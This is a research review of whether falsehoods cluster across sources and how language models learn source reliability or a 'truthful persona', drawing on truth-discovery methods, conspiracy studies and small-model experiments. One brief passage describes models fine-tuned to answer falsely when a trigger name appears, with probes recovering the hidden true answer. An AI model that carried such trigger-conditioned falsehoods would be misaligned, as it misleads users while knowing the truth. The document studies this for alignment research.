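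The same false sentence can also have more than one cause. Tschofenig, Vicinanza and colleagues (2026), in *Conspiracy Theory Rabbit Holes Emerge via Interacting Contagions*, labelled tweets from early 2020, many of which promoted the drug hydroxychloroquine as an effective treatment for COVID-19. They counted these tweets as conspiratorial only if they also alleged something sinister, such as health authorities suppressing evidence that the drug worked. Someone who wrote only that the drug worked may have trusted an early report. The medical error is the same in both cases, but a reader can infer far more about what else the writer is likely to claim from the allegation.

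Deliberate deceit may be the hardest kind of falsehood to detect from a single page. A competent liar imitates a reliable source and tells the truth wherever a lie would gain nothing, so most of a fraudulent health site might be accurate descriptions of symptoms.

Honest slips and outdated facts receive less attention than lies and conspiracy theories, but they can be common. *Truth Finding on the Deep Web* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2015) compared data on the same 1,000 stocks from 55 websites in July 2011, and on the same 1,200 flights from 38 websites that December. The websites gave more than one value for 70% of the items, such as a share's trading volume or a flight's departure time, even though the researchers had chosen these subjects because they expected fairly clean data. The paper attributed nearly half of these conflicts to ambiguity, such as websites defining a term differently,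 about 20% to out-of-date data and about 30% to plain mistakes. None of these causes involves a motive to mislead or a view of the world. Carelessness or slow updates could still make some websites less reliable than others, but they give no reason to expect a website with a wrong departure gate to be wrong about vaccines.

### Why independent errors scatter

Despite this variety, there is a general argument that truth should stand out in a large collection of text. Most questions have one right answer and many wrong ones, so people who answer independently agree with each other when they are right and mostly disagree when they are wrong.

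Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2015), in *Data Fusion*, express the argument in a formula. Suppose that two independent sources answer a question correctly with probabilities A₁ and A₂, and that there are n wrong answers, all equally tempting. The probability that both give the right answer is A₁A₂, and the probability that both give the same wrong answer is

(1 − A₁)(1 − A₂) / n.

If each source is right only 40% of the time and there are ten wrong answers, the probability that both are right is 0.16, and the probability that both give the same wrong answer is 0.036. When they agree, they are therefore right 82% of the time, although each is usually wrong.

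Agreement can also reveal which sources are reliable, without an answer key. Suppose that three websites make independent errors on a long list of questions, and that the possible errors are so varied that two websites almost never make the same one. Two websites then agree only when both are right, so their rate of agreement is the product of their accuracies. If A and B agree on 72% of the questions, A and C on 45%, and B and C on 40%, the accuracy of A is

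√(0.72 × 0.45 / 0.40) = 0.90.

The accuracy of B is then 0.72 / 0.90 = 0.80 and that of C is 0.45 / 0.90 = 0.50, both calculated without checking any answers.

Statisticians have used this idea for decades. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, applied it to patient records, where observers may record different answers and nobody knows the true one. Their algorithm guesses the true answers, estimates each observer's error rates from that guess, uses those rates to improve the guess, and repeats until the estimates settle. Computer scientists later developed similar methods, called truth discovery, for conflicting information on the web. In the basic form that *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) describes, each source has a single weight, which reflects the probability that its information is trustworthy. This form assumes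 that a source is equally reliable on every subject, and its success on one kind of data is not evidence that the assumption is true.

The same regularity is present in a language model's training text, although the model doesn't run these algorithms. If a thousand documents give the same date for a battle and fifty give various wrong dates, training clearly favors learning the common date. To some extent, it also favors learning which sources tend to match the others. Krestnikov's models preferred correct solutions when errors were random but not when they followed one consistent rule, which is at least compatible with this.

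On this argument, a model could learn a coherent group of truthful sources without learning a coherent group of untruthful ones. Reliable sources on different subjects agree with each other where their subjects overlap, but unreliable sources need not agree on anything. The model's concept of an untruthful source might therefore just be any source outside the consensus.

### When errors agree

All of this depends on errors being independent. If the two sources that are right 40% of the time share a false theory, so that each gives the same wrong answer whenever it is wrong, the probability that both are wrong and agree rises from 0.036 to 0.36. When they agree, they are then right only 31% of the time.

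Copying can produce even worse results. Add a fourth website, D, that copies everything from C. C and D agree on 100% of the questions, and each agrees with A on 45%. Applied to A, C and D, the method gives C an accuracy of

√(1.00 × 0.45 / 0.45) = 1.00.

D gets the same score, while the estimate for A falls to 0.45. The method ranks the best source as the worst because it counts copying as independent confirmation.

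Dong and colleagues illustrate the problem with five websites that list the employers of five computer scientists. Only one website lists all five correctly. Three of the websites are independent, and a majority vote among them gives the right employer for four of the scientists and a tie for the fifth. Giving more weight to the websites that did well on the other four breaks the tie correctly. But the other two websites copy the least accurate of the three, and when they are included in the vote, the majority is wrong about three scientists.

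Shared errors can expose the copying, because independent websites should rarely make the same unusual mistake, whereas accurate ones will share many true answers even if they are independent. The method by Dong and colleagues therefore treats shared false answers as much stronger evidence of copying than shared true ones, and discounts the votes of probable copiers. It doesn't know in advance which answers are false, so it alternates between estimating that and detecting copiers. It works less well for popular misconceptions, which many people may hold without having read the same page.

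Copying is common in practice. In the stock and flight data, Li and colleagues observed that websites shared data with each other, often data of low quality. Only 70% of the correct values appeared on more than half of the websites, and over 10% appeared on no more websites than an alternative value. Methods that weigh sources found the correct value for 96% of items on average, but inaccurate estimates of reliability or copying could make the results worse. News websites form much larger networks of copied stories. *Specious Sites* (Hanley, Kumar and Durumeric, 2023) tracked 52,036 narratives across 1,334 unreliable news websites and identified which websites did the most to originate and amplify them.

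Copied falsehoods and shared false theories are both patterns that a language model can usefully learn. They also make some untruthful sources agree with one another more than sources that err independently. Untruthful text should therefore cluster around particular stories and theories, and the sources in one cluster may have little to do with those in another. Conspiracy writing is the natural place to look for such a cluster, since its writers copy each other's stories and share a general idea of how the world works.

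### Conspiracy theories on X

Tschofenig and colleagues tracked what individual Twitter (now X) users wrote during the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic. They found the users through two hashtags, #coronahoax and #virushoax, and also collected their other tweets from the period, for a total of 7.6 million tweets by 7,416 users. They identified 15 conspiracy narratives, including claims that 5G masts caused COVID-19, that hospitals were secretly empty and that Vladimir Putin secretly controls Donald Trump. For each narrative, they labelled at least about 500 tweets by hand and tuned a small language model to distinguish tweets that endorse the narrative from tweets that only mention or criticise it.

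The main measure is the hazard, the rate at which people who have not yet done something start to do it. Immediately after a user first endorsed any theory, the hazard of endorsing another was nearly 20 times that of users who had endorsed none. It then declined, returning to the original level after about 17 days. After a user's seventh theory, the return took about 38 days.

Users usually moved on to a theory related to one they had already endorsed. The researchers measured the similarity of two theories by comparing numerical representations of the tweets endorsing them. The more two theories differed, the less their endorsers overlapped, with a correlation of 0.47. The researchers then sorted the theories into six groups by similarity. For example, one group contained theories about vaccines, Bill Gates and Anthony Fauci, and another contained QAnon and Pizzagate. The theory about Putin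 and Trump formed its own group. The hazard of endorsing a theory was about half as high when it came from a group new to the user as when it came from a familiar one.

The timing followed the same pattern. Among users who endorsed two theories from one group and then two from another, the median gap was 21.9 hours between the first two theories, 75.8 hours between the second and third, and 23.4 hours between the last two. This pattern disappeared when the researchers grouped theories by when they first appeared or when they were most popular, so it is not just a result of several theories being in the news at once. It is what we would expect if there were a general variable for conspiracy writing with more specific ones beneath it.

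Tschofenig and colleagues interpret these results as evidence that endorsing a theory changes what a person finds believable. They acknowledge that their data cannot establish this, and part of the effect could come from lasting differences between people. Suppose that a tenth of users endorse a new theory every ten days on average and the rest every thousand days, and that nobody ever changes. The average hazard at the start is

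0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.001 = 0.0109 per day.

Among the first users to endorse a theory, about 92% come from the active tenth, so their average hazard is about 0.092, more than eight times as high. Bursts of activity could add to the immediate jump. Someone who tweets during only two hours a day is 12 times as likely to post a new theory in one of those hours as in an average hour. A single tweet can also endorse two theories, such as one about Gates and one about vaccines. The researchers recorded simultaneous endorsements as a minute apart, so these tweets would raise the hazard just after a first endorsement and make the two theories look more similar.

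The choice of users and claims matters more than the cause of the pattern for judging how far untruthfulness clusters. Every user had tweeted a hashtag that calls the pandemic a hoax, though some may have done so to mock it. The study therefore cannot show how often an ordinary user who posts one conspiracy theory goes on to post another. Every narrative was a conspiracy theory, and the researchers deliberately left out misinformation that involved no plot. They also did not measure errors about subjects such as tax or history. The 20-fold increase is strong evidence that conspiracy theories cluster in the writing of people like these, but almost nothing can be inferred from it about falsehood in general.

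The classifiers also missed many endorsements, because the researchers set a high threshold to avoid false accusations. On hand-labelled tweets, the share of endorsements caught ranged from 94% for the theory about empty hospitals to 36% for theories about Democrats. Some endorsements recorded as a user's first were therefore probably later ones.

A pattern across one person's tweets also helps a language model only if the tweets appear together in its training data or carry the same name. Web pages are longer, and a single page can combine several theories. In their review of earlier research, Miani and colleagues report that conspiracy pages connect unrelated themes, such as COVID-19, 5G and the financier George Soros, more than mainstream pages do. This is closer to the pattern the Truth Co-occurrence Hypothesis requires, but again only for conspiracy theories.

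### Do untruthful sources share a style?

A model could recognise a group of sources by style even when they write about new subjects. The LOCO corpus can be used to compare styles while holding subject matter roughly constant. It contains 23,937 documents from 58 conspiracy websites and 72,806 from 92 mainstream ones, all retrieved with the same 47 search topics, such as Princess Diana's death and the Moon landings. The documents from conspiracy sites averaged 1,236 words, and those from mainstream sites averaged 806. The most typical conspiracy documents contained more words about power, aggression and deception than the others. They also contained more expressions of certainty, more questions and more uses of "we" and "they".

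About half of the word categories that distinguished LOCO's conspiracy documents had also distinguished users of Reddit's conspiracy forum in an earlier study, so the two kinds of source share some vocabulary. The type of site usually matches the content of its pages, but not always. Miani, Hills and Bangerter judged 60 documents from conspiracy sites and 60 from mainstream sites without knowing which were which. They classified 85% of the first group as conspiratorial and 92% of the second as not conspiratorial.

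Corso, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Among Us*, tested whether people who post in Reddit's conspiracy forum can be recognised from their comments in other forums, such as those about food, books or home repairs. They analysed about 510 million comments in 22 popular forums. For each user in each forum, they averaged 110 features, mostly the frequencies of different types of word. In each forum, they trained a classifier to distinguish users who had commented at least once in the conspiracy forum from an equal number who never had. The classifiers' median accuracy was 87%, where guessing would give 50%. The same method achieved only 69% for users of a men's rights forum and 60% for users of a large general forum. Much of the difference was present before users first commented in the conspiracy forum, which suggests that people who write in a certain way are drawn to it.

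A single classifier trained on all the forums together was less accurate, at 76%. It scored 2.5 to 17 percentage points lower than the classifiers for individual forums. The signs of a conspiracy forum user varied by forum. Anger was one in forums about food and home repairs, while words about mental processes mattered more in forums about science and news. Corso and colleagues conclude that these users have no universal linguistic fingerprint.

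That conclusion may be slightly too strong. An accuracy of 76% is still far above chance, and swearing and filler words predicted conspiracy forum users in at least half of the individual classifiers. Some of the drop in accuracy may have come from differences between the forums. If everyone swears in one forum and hardly anyone does in another, the same amount of swearing means different things in each, and a combined classifier can't adjust for this without information about which forum the text came from. A large language model usually has more context. The results therefore fit a weak general style combined with stronger local ones.

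Evidence from Twitter also suggests that the style depends on the setting. *Unveiling Online Conspiracy Theorists* (2024) finds that conspiracy users' tweets were harder to read than other users' tweets, with richer vocabulary, more digits and question marks, and fewer named people, places and organisations. Difficult vocabulary may make a theory look well researched, which swearing in a food forum would not.

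None of these classifiers learned to recognise falsehood. Corso and colleagues included anyone who had commented even once in the conspiracy forum, and some of those people may have gone there to argue, though stricter thresholds gave similar results. These users' comments on unrelated subjects, such as bread, are probably as accurate as anyone else's. To find out whether false news has a distinct style, researchers would need to train a classifier on false news about one subject and test it on false news about another, with different publishers in each set. Otherwise the classifier may learn to recognise the publishers, as happened with the fake news corpus whose classifiers fell to near-chance accuracy on claims from outside it.

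### What ratings of news sites measure

The best evidence for a general dimension of reliability comes from expert ratings of whole websites. *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets* (Lin, Lasser and colleagues, 2023) compared six sets of these ratings, which together covered 11,520 news sites. The experts used different criteria, including factual accuracy, bias and transparency, but their ratings all correlated positively, with correlations from 0.32 to 0.86. After the researchers filled in missing ratings with statistical estimates, a single dimension accounted for 68% of the variance. Reuters was at the top of that scale, and Natural News and Infowars were near the bottom.

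This factor shows that experts who judge the same site tend to reach similar conclusions. It doesn't establish a general factor for untruthfulness across subjects, because the experts could agree just as well if every bad site were wrong about only one subject and each had a different one. The ratings also measure more than accuracy. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, scores them on nine criteria, and *Friends as Sensors* (2026) notes that the scores describe the credibility of a source, not the accuracy of its individual articles. Lin and colleagues add that low-quality sites often reprint accurate reports from agencies such as the Associated Press. A model that learned to distrust everything on such a site would be wrong about those reports.

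Conspiracy content accounts for part of the difference between reliable and unreliable sites. In their study of essays, Miani and colleagues also had a language model rate articles on politically divisive subjects for conspiratorial language. The ratings correlated at −0.67 with the reliability of the sites that published them, so the two measures share less than half their variance. Some of the rest may be measurement error, but unreliable sites also have other faults, such as partisan distortion and misleading advertising.

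Researchers could use existing data to test more directly whether sites that mislead readers about vaccines also tend to mislead them about elections, wars or the climate. According to *Role of Search Engines in the Amplification and Suppression of LGBTIQ+ Polarization* (2025), NewsGuard's database lists the topics on which each site has published disinformation. Researchers could tabulate these topics, but they would need to adjust for how many articles each site publishes, since a site that publishes more has more chances to be wrong on every topic.

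## Small models trained on artificial sources

Researchers can test how the clustering of errors affects what a model learns by training small models on text they generate themselves. They choose how many sources there are, what each one gets wrong, and whether errors on different subjects occur together. This effect is hard to isolate in existing large language models because nobody can rerun their pretraining on text in which errors do not cluster.

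### The arithmetic experiment

Joshi and colleagues used this method to test the second part of the persona hypothesis, that a model can represent truthful sources as a group only if those sources have something in common. Their sources write equations. Every line of training text has the form

a | x op y = z

where a is the name of a source, op is an invented operator, x and y are whole numbers and z is the answer. Each operator has two meanings, and a random choice makes one of them the true one. If the true meaning were addition and the false one subtraction, a truthful source would usually write that 3 op 2 = 5, and an untruthful source that 3 op 2 = 1.

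A program picks the source, the operator and the numbers at random. It then uses the operator's true meaning with a probability that depends on both the source and the operator. This probability is between 0.8 and 1 if the source is truthful about the operator and between 0 and 0.2 if it is not, so no source is always right or always wrong. The researchers trained a small four-layer transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, on this text. They trained it from scratch, so it could learn about the sources only from the equations.

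Their first experiment had four sources, A to D, and 8 to 20 operators. In the persona condition, A and B were truthful about every operator, and C and D about none. In the mixed condition, each source was truthful about a different set of operators, so the true equations had nothing in common except being true. The researchers trained a probe on the model's activations at the equals sign to predict whether the model's answer would be true. They trained it on half of the operators and tested it on the other half, so it couldn't succeed by memorising which source is right about which operator.

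The probe scored higher in the persona condition than in the mixed condition for every number of operators, and its scores in the mixed condition varied more. But the conditions also differ in how much of the text is true, which might affect the scores. In the mixed condition, at most one source in four is truthful about any given operator, compared with two in four in the persona condition.

A second experiment tested more directly whether a model extends what it has learned about a source to a new subject. It had seven sources and four operators. Sources A, B and C wrote equations with all four operators, while D, E, F and G never used the fourth. In the table, T means a source usually uses an operator's true meaning, and U means it usually uses the false one.

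| Condition | Source | Operator 1 | Operator 2 | Operator 3 | Operator 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona | A | T | T | T | T |
| Persona | B | T | T | T | T |
| Persona | C | U | U | U | U |
| Mixed | A | T | T | U | U |
| Mixed | B | U | U | T | T |
| Mixed | C | U | T | U | T |
| Both | D | U | U | U | never seen |
| Both | E | U | U | T | never seen |
| Both | F | U | T | T | never seen |
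| Both | G | T | T | T | never seen |

After training, the researchers asked the model to complete equations in which D, E, F and G used operator 4. In the persona condition, the probability of the true answer rose steadily from D, the least truthful of the four, to G, the most truthful. The mixed condition showed no consistent trend, and the model usually completed G's equations with the false answer, although G had been truthful about everything else.

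Joshi and colleagues attribute this to the model treating G like the most similar other source in its training data. In the mixed condition, G agrees with A about operators 1 and 2, with B only about operator 3, and with C only about operator 2. A is the closest match, and it uses the false meaning of operator 4.

The mixed condition therefore contains an accidental pattern: A, B and C each have opposite entries for operators 1 and 4. A model that learned this pattern would predict the false answer for G and the true answer for D, E and F. Such coincidences are hard to avoid with only three sources. If there were thousands of sources with unrelated errors, the coincidences would mostly disappear, and the best forecast for G would be the average for operator 4.

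Matching sources by their past agreement also explains the persona condition. G agrees with A and B on all three operators, and D agrees with C on all three. E and F match neither group completely, and their results varied more between runs. The model only needs to learn that sources that have agreed so far tend to keep agreeing, which doesn't require a concept of truth. The researchers assigned the labels "true" and "false" at random, and swapping them would not change the equations. So the experiment shows that a model can learn which group a source belongs to and use this to predict what the source will write about a new subject, but it can't show that the model treats one group as the truthful one.

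### Two answers in the same model

A model could use its knowledge of a source by first identifying the group and then working out that group's answer, or by working out both answers and then choosing one. To find out which, Joshi and colleagues trained one probe to read the true answer to an equation from the activations of the model from the persona condition, and another to read the false answer. Each probe predicted the first digit on which the two answers differ, before the model had written it. As a control, they trained probes to read the answer for an unrelated operator.

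| Source in the equation | Accuracy for the true answer | Accuracy for the false answer |
|---|---|---|
| D | 92.7% | 96.4% |
| E | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| F | 97.8% | 90.8% |
| G | 100% | 79.3% |
| Control probes, all sources | 45–48% | 24–25% |

Both answers were readable for every source, including the false answer for the truthful source G. The model apparently computes both, and the source's name determines which one it writes. If larger models work the same way, further training could make a model more or less truthful without teaching it new facts, just by changing which answer it picks.

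Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) found related evidence in larger models. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, they finetuned existing models to make systematic errors only when the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. When it did, probes could usually still recover the correct answer, especially from the middle layers. The best method recovered 89% of the gap in AUROC between truthful and untruthful contexts.

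### Limits of the arithmetic

Joshi and colleagues acknowledge several differences between their equations and real text. Each equation starts with its source's name, whereas a language model usually has to infer the writer from the text. True and false answers are equally hard to compute, but in real text one may be simpler than the other. The truthful sources also agree about nearly everything, unlike real ones.

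A further limit, more important for whether untruthfulness forms one cluster, is that each operator has only one false meaning. Two untruthful sources therefore give the same wrong answer to the same question most of the time, and they agree with each other as much as truthful sources do. In real text, truth stands out partly because independent errors scatter over many wrong answers, which doesn't happen here. An untruthful group in this experiment is more like websites that all promote one theory than websites that are each careless in their own way. The second experiment's persona condition also has just one untruthful source, C, that uses all four operators. The experiment therefore can't show whether a model would group sources whose errors have nothing in common.

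### Random errors that appear together

In the paper that proposed the Truth Co-occurrence Hypothesis, Ravfogel and colleagues tested random errors. Their artificial documents each contain two statements that pair a subject with an attribute, such as "Churchill's nationality" with "British". In the main version, both attributes are correct in 99% of the documents. In the other 1%, both are random picks from 512 possibilities. The documents have no named sources, differences in style or shared false beliefs, so the only sign that the second statement will be wrong is an error in the first.

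A one-layer transformer learned to use that sign, but slowly. Within about 1,000 training steps it had memorised the correct attributes, and it predicted them with near certainty even after an error earlier in the document. Its activations did not begin to separate documents with a true first statement from those with a false one until about 7,500 steps. By then it had seen roughly a million documents, of which about 10,000 would have been false. Around the same time, it became less confident about the second attribute whenever the first was wrong. The separation appeared even when only one document in a thousand was false, though it took longer.

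The researchers worked out how this happens in a simplified version of the model. When the model processes a subject, it adds the attribute stored for that subject and subtracts the subject itself. When it processes an attribute, it adds the subject stored for that attribute and subtracts the attribute itself. After a correct statement, these additions and subtractions cancel out. After a wrong one, four unrelated pieces are left over. If each piece has length 1, the squared length of their sum is 4. Normalization then rescales the whole list of activations to a fixed length. The leftover pieces take up part of that length, so the stored answer to the next question becomes weaker and the model's prediction less certain.

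No two false documents needed to share a false belief, so untruthful text can form a cluster without its sources agreeing, as long as their errors appear close together. But the variable the model learns here differs from the one in the arithmetic experiment. With random errors, knowing that a document is unreliable can only make the model less confident, since nothing indicates which wrong attribute comes next. In the arithmetic experiment, each operator has one false meaning, so the model can use the same knowledge to predict exactly which false answer comes next. By the entropy formula that Ravfogel and colleagues use, learning the variable improves prediction by about the same amount in both cases, even though only the arithmetic model would state falsehoods with confidence when imitating an unreliable source.

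The same group repeated the test with sentences about real people and places, using transformers of two, five and nine layers. The sentences came from a collection of simple facts, such as which language a person speaks, and the researchers made false versions by swapping in another answer of the same type. The results were similar. A false statement about someone's language lowered the model's confidence in the next statement about a language. However, the researchers trained each model on only one kind of fact and left generalization between kinds to future work, so the experiment doesn't test whether a false statement about a language would also lower confidence in one about a capital city or a tax rate.

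A model can also develop a truth direction without falsehoods clustering in its training text. In the simplified model, which always averages all the preceding text, true and false statements became separable even when every training document was true. This did not happen in the version that could learn which earlier words to use. Without false documents in the training text, keeping track of the first statement would not have improved that version's predictions.

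### Learning which sources to trust

Training can also change how much a model learns from a source's later claims. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, gave famous people random aliases and finetuned a model with 2.8 billion parameters on two kinds of text. Some lines defined an alias, such as one stating that "xyz" stands for Cleopatra. Others were questions and answers about the aliases, such as what xyz did for a living. Each definition began with one of two meaningless six-letter tags. One tag marked reliable definitions, which always matched the answers, and the other marked unreliable definitions, which never did.

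The researchers then trained the model on definitions of new aliases, some with each tag, without any questions. This second stage did not reward the model for treating the tags differently. Yet the model later answered questions about the new aliases better if their definitions had the reliable tag. The difference was small but statistically significant.

The effect also depended on how reliable the tags had been. When the tags were unrelated to whether a definition was right, the model treated them alike. When one tag's definitions were right 95% of the time and the other's were wrong 95% of the time, the model absorbed a wrong definition with the mostly reliable tag more readily than a right one with the mostly unreliable tag. This happened even though its training text included answers that contradicted the wrong definition.

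When the researchers asked the model directly for the name behind an alias, it did better on definitions with a tag it had never seen than on definitions with the reliable tag. Part of the effect may therefore come from learning to discount the unreliable tag rather than to favor the reliable one. But when training had only one stage, the model did better with the reliable tag. The researchers offer two possible mechanisms and consider neither conclusive. They also reproduced a weak form of the effect in a small model trained from scratch on lists of numbers, so the effect doesn't depend on prior knowledge of reliable websites.

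This kind of trust affects what a model retains from its training, whereas the persona hypothesis concerns how a model continues a given text. There were also only two sources, each with its own tag. A model could behave this way by keeping a separate record for each source, without grouping sources.

*Formality is Favored* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to testing for groups. The researchers wrote short biographies of 1,000 invented people, with conflicting versions of each person's birth date, birthplace, university, subject and employer. One version began with the name of a fictional newspaper from group A, and the other with the name of one from group B. For some people, the researchers added more biographies with no named source, most of which agreed with group A. For the rest, the training text contained only one version from each group and no other evidence about which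 was right.

After finetuning on this text, a model with 7 billion parameters tended to prefer group A's version for people about whom there was no other evidence. The preference grew with the share of the added biographies that supported group A, and it disappeared when support was equal. The model's activations for newspapers in the same group also moved closer together. The newspapers in group A had nothing in common except that other texts tended to confirm them, so this is fairly direct evidence that agreement with the majority can turn separate sources into a group. But the test covered the same five kinds of fact as the training, so it doesn't show whether a newspaper's good record on birthplaces would make the model more likely to favor its claims about medicine.

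The model also had preferences from its original training. When a biography in newspaper style contradicted one in the style of a novel, it favoured the newspaper version in 63.9% of comparisons, and it favoured correct spelling over poor spelling in 59.5%. This supports the suspicion that a "truthful persona" could rest partly on formal prose and good spelling. Li and colleagues could erase the preference for newspaper style by giving both styles equal support from other texts, and reverse it by giving the novel style nine times as much. So a model seems to use style as a clue to whether other texts will support a claim.

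Developers could make sources easier to recognise by labelling documents during pretraining. *MAPLE* (2026) reports that including information such as web addresses in the news text used for training gave a modest but consistent benefit over supplying it only when the model answers a question. The address probably contributed most, since it often reveals the country and the outlet. The study examined answers that differ by location, such as who the president is, rather than reliability, but it suggests that models trained on text without this information lose a useful clue about who is writing.

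### Random errors and consistent ones

A model can learn correct answers from unreliable sources without learning anything about the sources. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) created simulated experts who write paragraphs about a fictional world. In one experiment, each expert knew only 20% of the facts and filled in the rest with random wrong answers of the right type, such as the wrong country for a birthplace. A model finetuned on the writing of 100 such experts answered more than 80% of questions correctly when it always gave its most probable answer.

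As with websites that err independently, the right answer is the most common one, because about 20 of the 100 experts give it and the other 80 are split among different wrong answers. When the model instead sampled answers in proportion to their probability, its accuracy stayed close to that of the experts. The experts were all equally reliable, so there was no better group for the model to identify. *Transcendence* (2024) describes the same effect in chess, where models trained on the games of many players can outperform all of them by avoiding their individual mistakes.

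Shared misconceptions are harder to outvote. Abreu and colleagues point out that a model can still learn the right answers if experts write mostly about what they know. In their setup, an expert who knows a share s of a subject writes down a fact about it with probability

αs + (1 − α),

where α measures how far experts keep to their own fields. Suppose that 10% of experts know everything about a subject and the other 90% know nothing and share one false belief about it. If α is 0.9, the first group writes down every fact and the second only a tenth of them. The right answer then gets 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.09) = 53% of the mentions. If α is 0.8, it gets only 36%, and the misconception wins. In their experiments, accuracy rose with α and became nearly perfect when there were enough experts.

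Krestnikov made the most direct comparison between random and consistent errors. The models modestly preferred correct solutions to random errors, but not to errors from one false rule. Much of the paper concerns how easily a researcher can overestimate such a preference. For example, a model might give the correct answer a probability of 50% and each of ten wrong answers 5%. It has only copied the frequencies in its training text, where half of the solutions were correct, but the correct answer will still beat any single wrong answer it is compared with.

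This problem led Krestnikov to withdraw the main argument of the paper's first version, that models resist inconsistent falsehoods. The evidence was that the correct answer won 79% of such comparisons when models were trained on errors from two false rules, up from 47% with one. But the correct answer's share of the total probability, compared with all possible wrong answers together, stayed at about 48%. Krestnikov now relies on that share.

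A later experiment scored every model against the same list of about 17 possible wrong answers per problem and changed only how the training text picked among them. When the choice was random, a model with 474 million parameters assigned 54.9% of the total probability to the correct answer. This fell to 43.4% when a single digit in the problem determined the choice, but was 54.8% when the choice followed a rule too complicated for the model to learn. Models with up to 3.08 billion parameters showed the same pattern for random and learnable errors. The advantage of truth therefore seems to depend on whether a model can predict the errors, not on whether a rule produced them.

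The correct answer still got about 65% when compared only with the wrong answer that the digit selected, so the 43.4% figure does not mean that the model came to prefer the falsehood. The lower total may reflect a general loss of confidence. One simple false rule of a different design also left the correct answer with a small advantage, which Krestnikov cannot explain.

When wrong solutions outnumbered correct ones, the two kinds of error had different effects. Models favoured the false solution in 72% of comparisons when one consistent false rule produced 60% of the solutions, and in 90% when it produced 80%. With four random errors for every correct solution, a model with 86 million parameters still gave the correct one 36% of the total, compared with the 20% expected from copying frequencies. Models can therefore come to favour a common false theory over the correct one, which scattered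 mistakes don't cause in the same way. In the arithmetic experiment, by contrast, every equation named its source, so the model could learn both meanings of an operator and use the right one for each source.

### How strongly the errors cluster

In these experiments, text produced a shared variable if each recognisable source was consistently reliable or unreliable on nearly every subject, or if false statements appeared in the same documents, even when they had nothing else in common. But the correlations were far stronger than those among people's beliefs.

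In the arithmetic experiment's persona condition, with half of the sources truthful, a truthful source is wrong about 10% of the time and an untruthful one about 90%. After one false equation, the probability that the same source's next equation is false, with a different operator, is

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82,

compared with 0.5 for all sources. By the earlier formula for yes-or-no claims, r is then (0.82 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.64. The table compares this with the other artificial text and with two rough estimates from surveys.

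| Two claims from the same source or document | Correlation between their being false |
|---|---|
| Artificial documents with random errors | about 1 |
| Artificial equations, persona condition | 0.64 |
| Two well-known conspiracy theories, people in Manchester | about 0.19 |
| Two misconceptions about psychology, US students | about 0.02 |

A model that sees thousands of claims from one source can use much weaker correlations, because it can estimate how reliable the source is on each subject. The relevant correlation is then between a source's reliability on one subject and its reliability on another, which is about 0.98 in the persona condition. Among the US students, the number of misconceptions about psychology correlated with belief in conspiracies at only 0.25 or less.

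A weaker correlation may still produce a weaker version of the variable. In the experiment with tags, the difference between the two sources grew gradually as the tags became more reliable. Conspiracy websites, which copy one another and often combine several theories on a page, may resemble the artificial text closely enough for a model to learn a variable for them. A writer who is wrong about vaccines but right about tax law is more like the sources in the mixed condition, where the model's prediction for a new subject depended on which other source the writer resembled.

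## Prompting: does one false belief lead a model to predict others?

Prompting is the simplest way to find out which beliefs a large language model associates with each other. A researcher describes someone who holds one false belief and asks the model what else that person thinks. Prompting doesn't change the model's weights, so any link the model makes between beliefs comes from its earlier training on real text.

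### Conspiracy questionnaires

Corso, Pierri and De Francisci Morales (2025), in *Do Androids Dream of Unseen Puppeteers?*, gave language models questionnaires that psychologists use to measure people's belief in conspiracy theories. They combined four questionnaires, including those by Brotherton et al. and Bruder et al., and removed duplicates, which left 126 statements. They sorted these into five clusters: nothing happens by coincidence, secret groups hold power, science can't be trusted, the truth is hidden from the public, and UFOs. Four open-weight models (which anyone can download) with 24 to 32 billion parameters then predicted how a survey respondent would rate each statement, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

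When the prompt said nothing about the respondent, the average prediction was 3.8 for hidden truth, 3.4 for coincidences and 2.2 for UFOs. Some of the hidden-truth statements are true, which makes the 3.8 less alarming. One is that the government has secretly employed people to assassinate others, and the CIA's plots against Fidel Castro are well documented.

Next, the researchers added a list of the respondent's beliefs to the prompt. They took the list from one cluster and asked about another, or held back a fifth of the statements when they tested a cluster against itself. Average predicted agreement rose above 4.5 in all five clusters. It hardly changed for two sets of control statements, the oddball questions that surveys use to catch inattentive respondents and a questionnaire about open-minded thinking, so the lists didn't just make the models predict agreement with everything. Imagining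 a particular person doesn't explain the rise either, since prompts that gave only details such as age, sex and politics moved the answers towards the neutral 3.

Corso and his co-authors tested every combination of a source cluster and a set of questions, 35 in all, but published only averages over the source clusters. These can't show whether belief in UFOs predicts distrust of science as strongly as belief in secret groups does. They do set some limits, however. Suppose that the five source clusters count equally and that the average for UFO statements is exactly 4.5. Even if the list of UFO beliefs produced a perfect 5, the other four lists must have averaged

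(5 × 4.5 − 5) / 4 = 4.4.

Most of the rise from 2.2 therefore came from beliefs about other subjects. One list could still have had little effect, because if the other four each produced a 5, it could have produced as little as 2.5 without changing the average.

This is probably more transfer than real people show. In the survey by Brotherton and his co-authors, scores for government crimes and for aliens correlated at 0.49. Suppose that people average 2.5 on both, with a standard deviation of 1. Someone who scores 5 on government crimes is then 2.5 standard deviations above average, and the best linear prediction of their score on aliens is

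2.5 + 0.49 × 2.5 = 3.7.

A prediction of 4.5 would need a correlation of 0.8. The models may have learned a stereotype of a conspiracy believer who accepts every theory. This stereotype could have come from web pages that combine several theories, even if few readers believe every theory on the page.

The models also differed from people on open-mindedness. The questionnaire measures whether people consider other opinions and take account of evidence against their own beliefs. People who score higher tend to believe less in conspiracies, but the conspiracy prompts slightly raised the models' predicted scores. Corso and colleagues suggest that the models may have treated interest in alternative explanations as open-mindedness. Another possibility is that conspiracy writers describe themselves as open-minded, and the models predicted those self-descriptions. In either case, if the prompts had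 acted on a variable for generally poor thinking, the scores should have fallen.

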